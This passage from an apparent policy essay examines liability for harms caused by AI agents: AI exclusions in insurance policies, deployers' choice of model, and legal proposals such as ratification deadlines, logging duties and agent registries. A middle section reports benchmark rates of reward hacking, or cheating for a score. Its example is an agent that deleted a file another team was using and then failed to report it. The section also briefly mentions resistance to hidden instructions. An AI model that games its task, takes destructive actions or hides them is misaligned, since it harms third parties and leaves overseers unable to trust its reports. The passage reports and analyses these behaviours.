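- A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually doesn't pay for it. A deployer pays for its own monitoring, so it is less likely to do too much. If liability makes deployers over-cautious, they will more likely give up on useful systems than test them excessively.

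### Insurance policies that exclude AI

Insurance reduces how much of a loss a deployer pays, because the insurer pays most of any covered claim. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes even though nobody planned for that. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, they are now replacing it with explicit terms that exclude AI more often than they include it.

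Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for this. It comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk, whose forms much of the industry uses. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for insurance agents, describes three optional forms:

- **CG 40 47** removes generative AI claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, from a general liability policy.
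- **CG 40 48** removes only claims for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes claims for bodily injury and property damage from a separate product liability policy.

ISO defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, and a purchasing agent built on a language model probably does too, even if it only writes orders.

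Suppose the chair company's chatbot wrongly tells a restaurant that some bar stools meet the fire rules. One of the stools catches fire and burns a diner, who wins $400,000 from the company. If the company's policy covers claims above the first $10,000, the company pays $10,000, or 2.5% of the loss. If the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion and a court finds that the injury arose out of the chatbot's answer, the company pays all $400,000 and its own legal fees. The insurer and the company would probably dispute that point, because the stool's flammability also contributed to the injury.

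Under the exclusion, the company bears the loss only up to what it can pay. If it has $100,000 and the diner's loss is $400,000, the diner doesn't recover the other $300,000. For a deployer with little money, the exclusion moves most of a large loss from the insurer to the victim.

The forms matter less for financial losses, because general liability policies seldom cover those anyway. The deployer would have borne the airfare that Air Canada overcharged and the foam supplier's lost sale with or without the forms. But the law firm Jones Day (2026) advises that cyber insurance may cover a logistics failure involving AI, and that technology errors-and-omissions policies may cover some privacy claims.

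Some insurers are closing those routes as well. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors' liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to claims about a company's own AI policies and procedures. Directors sued for failing to supervise their company's AI could therefore have no cover.

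By July, nobody knew how many insurers were using the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but some might hold back because customers would dislike the gap in coverage. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the forms immediately. He has a financial interest in their adoption because he co-founded Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

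Testudo designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, for example in customer service. It covers injuries, property damage, defamation and leaked data. It also covers financial losses that AI errors cause to outsiders, which the policies with AI exclusions mostly never covered. It doesn't cover companies that build AI systems or customize them for sale. Munich Re and Armilla have also introduced generative AI cover.

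Specialist insurers could improve monitoring by requiring controls or charging careful companies less. But Testudo promised that its policy wouldn't involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". That will appeal to buyers, but an insurer that doesn't look closely at a company's precautions can't reward them accurately. A company with cheap, unaudited cover might monitor less than an uninsured one.

Insurers' AI exclusions may eventually let researchers test whether exposure to losses changes how companies monitor AI. Policies renew at different times, so for a while some companies will have lost their cover while similar ones still have it. Researchers could check whether the companies that lost cover start logging more or add human review. Insurers may exclude AI first at the companies they consider riskiest, and researchers would have to account for that.

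### Choosing a model that cheats less

Besides monitoring, a deployer can prevent harm by choosing a better-behaved model, and in December 2026 that choice mattered a great deal. The AI security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

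Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios and ran every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A deployer can disown this kind of harm because the job looks complete and somebody else discovers the damage.

The scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide for either problem to explain. But a model that seldom cheats may have other weaknesses. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, which may matter more than a low cheating rate for an agent that opens documents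 from unknown suppliers.

The share of losses a deployer bears could determine which model it buys. Suppose the chair company gives its software 10,000 jobs a month. One model costs $500 and does something harmful on 50 of them, while a better one costs $2,500 and does so on five. If each harmful job costs outsiders $100, the better model prevents $4,500 of harm for an extra $2,000. The company gains from switching only if it would pay for more than about 44% of that harm.

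Buying the better model, unlike keeping logs, creates no record of the company's own failures. Public scores also make it harder for a company to say it couldn't have known, because a victim can point out that a safer model was on sale. If deployers who bear their losses pay more for models that rarely cheat, developers have a reason to train such models even though their contracts cap their liability. There is no good evidence yet on whether deployers with more at stake choose these models.

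### Proposals for changing the incentives

The most direct response to asymmetric ratification is a deadline for accepting or refusing what an AI system did without authority. German law already lets the other party demand an answer, which is due within two weeks, and the draft contract terms from Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner require prompt notice. A deadline reduces the value of waiting to see where prices go. If silence counts as acceptance, a deadline also gives companies a reason to review their software's orders.

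The main objection to the deadline is that a small firm could miss it because it hadn't noticed a mistake, while a large firm could use software to sort thousands of orders in minutes and still refuse only the bad ones. Better explanations from the AI agent would help the small firm. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain their actions so that users can reverse a mistake or, better, prevent it.

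A deadline doesn't stop a company from choosing among separate deals, but a rule could do so by treating the gains a company keeps as authority for similar acts. If the chair company kept nine profitable $70,000 orders, it could not then call the tenth unauthorized, even if the software had placed all ten in one weekend. The law already contains parts of this idea. The Restatement counts a principal's tolerance of earlier acts as evidence of authority, and UNCITRAL's guide treats benefit as a sign of whose action it was. Under the rule, a spending limit that a company didn't enforce would give it almost no excuse, so companies would have more reason to put the limit in the code.

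Courts might find it hard to decide which acts are similar. A shop that would otherwise honor a mistaken discount to please a customer might refuse, for fear of having to honor the next thousand. Limiting the rule to acts the company knowingly profited from would reduce this danger. The tenth supplier would also need evidence of the other nine orders, which it could get only if the company kept records.

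Several authors would therefore require logs. Shapira and colleagues list Kolt and Yonadav Shavit's team among them. The Shavit team's 2023 paper for OpenAI also recommends automatic monitoring and human approval for high-stakes actions. *Acting with AI* and *Delegation Rights* go further and would count missing records against whoever should have kept them. This is probably the most valuable change for alignment, because it removes the reward for staying ignorant and because engineers need the same records to find out why a system failed.

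Logs can contain customers' private information, though, and storing and securing them costs money. A small deployer may be unable to record what happens inside another company's product. It would be fairer to make the vendor keep those logs and hold the deployer responsible only for records it controls. The duty to keep records should cover what the system did and who approved it. If it extended to employees' speculation about what might go wrong, they would stop writing it down.

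Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, whose work Shapira and colleagues cite, would use the law of unjust enrichment to take away profits that AI developers made unfairly at other people's expense. This approach targets the gain directly and could work where the harm is spread across thousands of people who each lost too little to sue.

Taking back a deployer's gain is a weak deterrent when the gain is much smaller than the harm. In the economic model, a deployer earns 100 from a job whether or not it causes a loss of 400. If it pays for none of that loss, it does no monitoring. If a court took back the 100 whenever harm occurred, the deployer would spend 6.9 on monitoring, a third of what it would spend if it paid for the whole loss. Courts would also struggle to work out which part of a company's profit came from the wrongful acts, and taking too much would discourage useful services.

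Taking a company's profits achieves little if it has already spent them. Shavell considered compulsory insurance as a remedy for that problem, and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that developers of advanced AI should have to carry it. The insurer could compensate victims and would have a reason to insist on precautions.

But it is easier for a law to make companies buy insurance than to make insurers sell it. While insurers are adding exclusions, a general mandate could keep small companies from deploying harmless systems and let insurers decide which new uses of AI go ahead. The case for mandatory insurance is stronger for systems that could seriously injure strangers, provided the insurer checks how the company monitors them.

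None of these remedies helps a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues propose the most ambitious solution, a new kind of company called an "A-corp" that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to do anything with legal effect. Anyone dealing with the agent could check the certificate against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

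The registry could also list each agent's spending limit, which would let the foam supplier's system reject an oversized order, as Desai and Riedl propose. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that deal with the public to be registered, and require businesses to check their certificates. They doubt that a voluntary system would be enough, partly because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with, and partly because pedestrians have no chance to inspect a car's credentials.

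An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they invested. An owner could therefore place a risky agent in an A-corp with almost no money, which would identify the person responsible without making that person pay. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could hold owners personally liable for underfunding an A-corp. A victim would still have to sue to find out how much funding was enough, so a minimum capital requirement might work better.

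Registration would also burden small businesses that use an agent for routine errands. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, and so would not apply to the foam order.

Online platforms may require AI agents to identify their owners before the law does. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed to it, although the customers had. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the case is before the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, a platform could admit only agents that identify their owner and prove their spending limit. It could also exclude a competitor's agent that had done nothing wrong.
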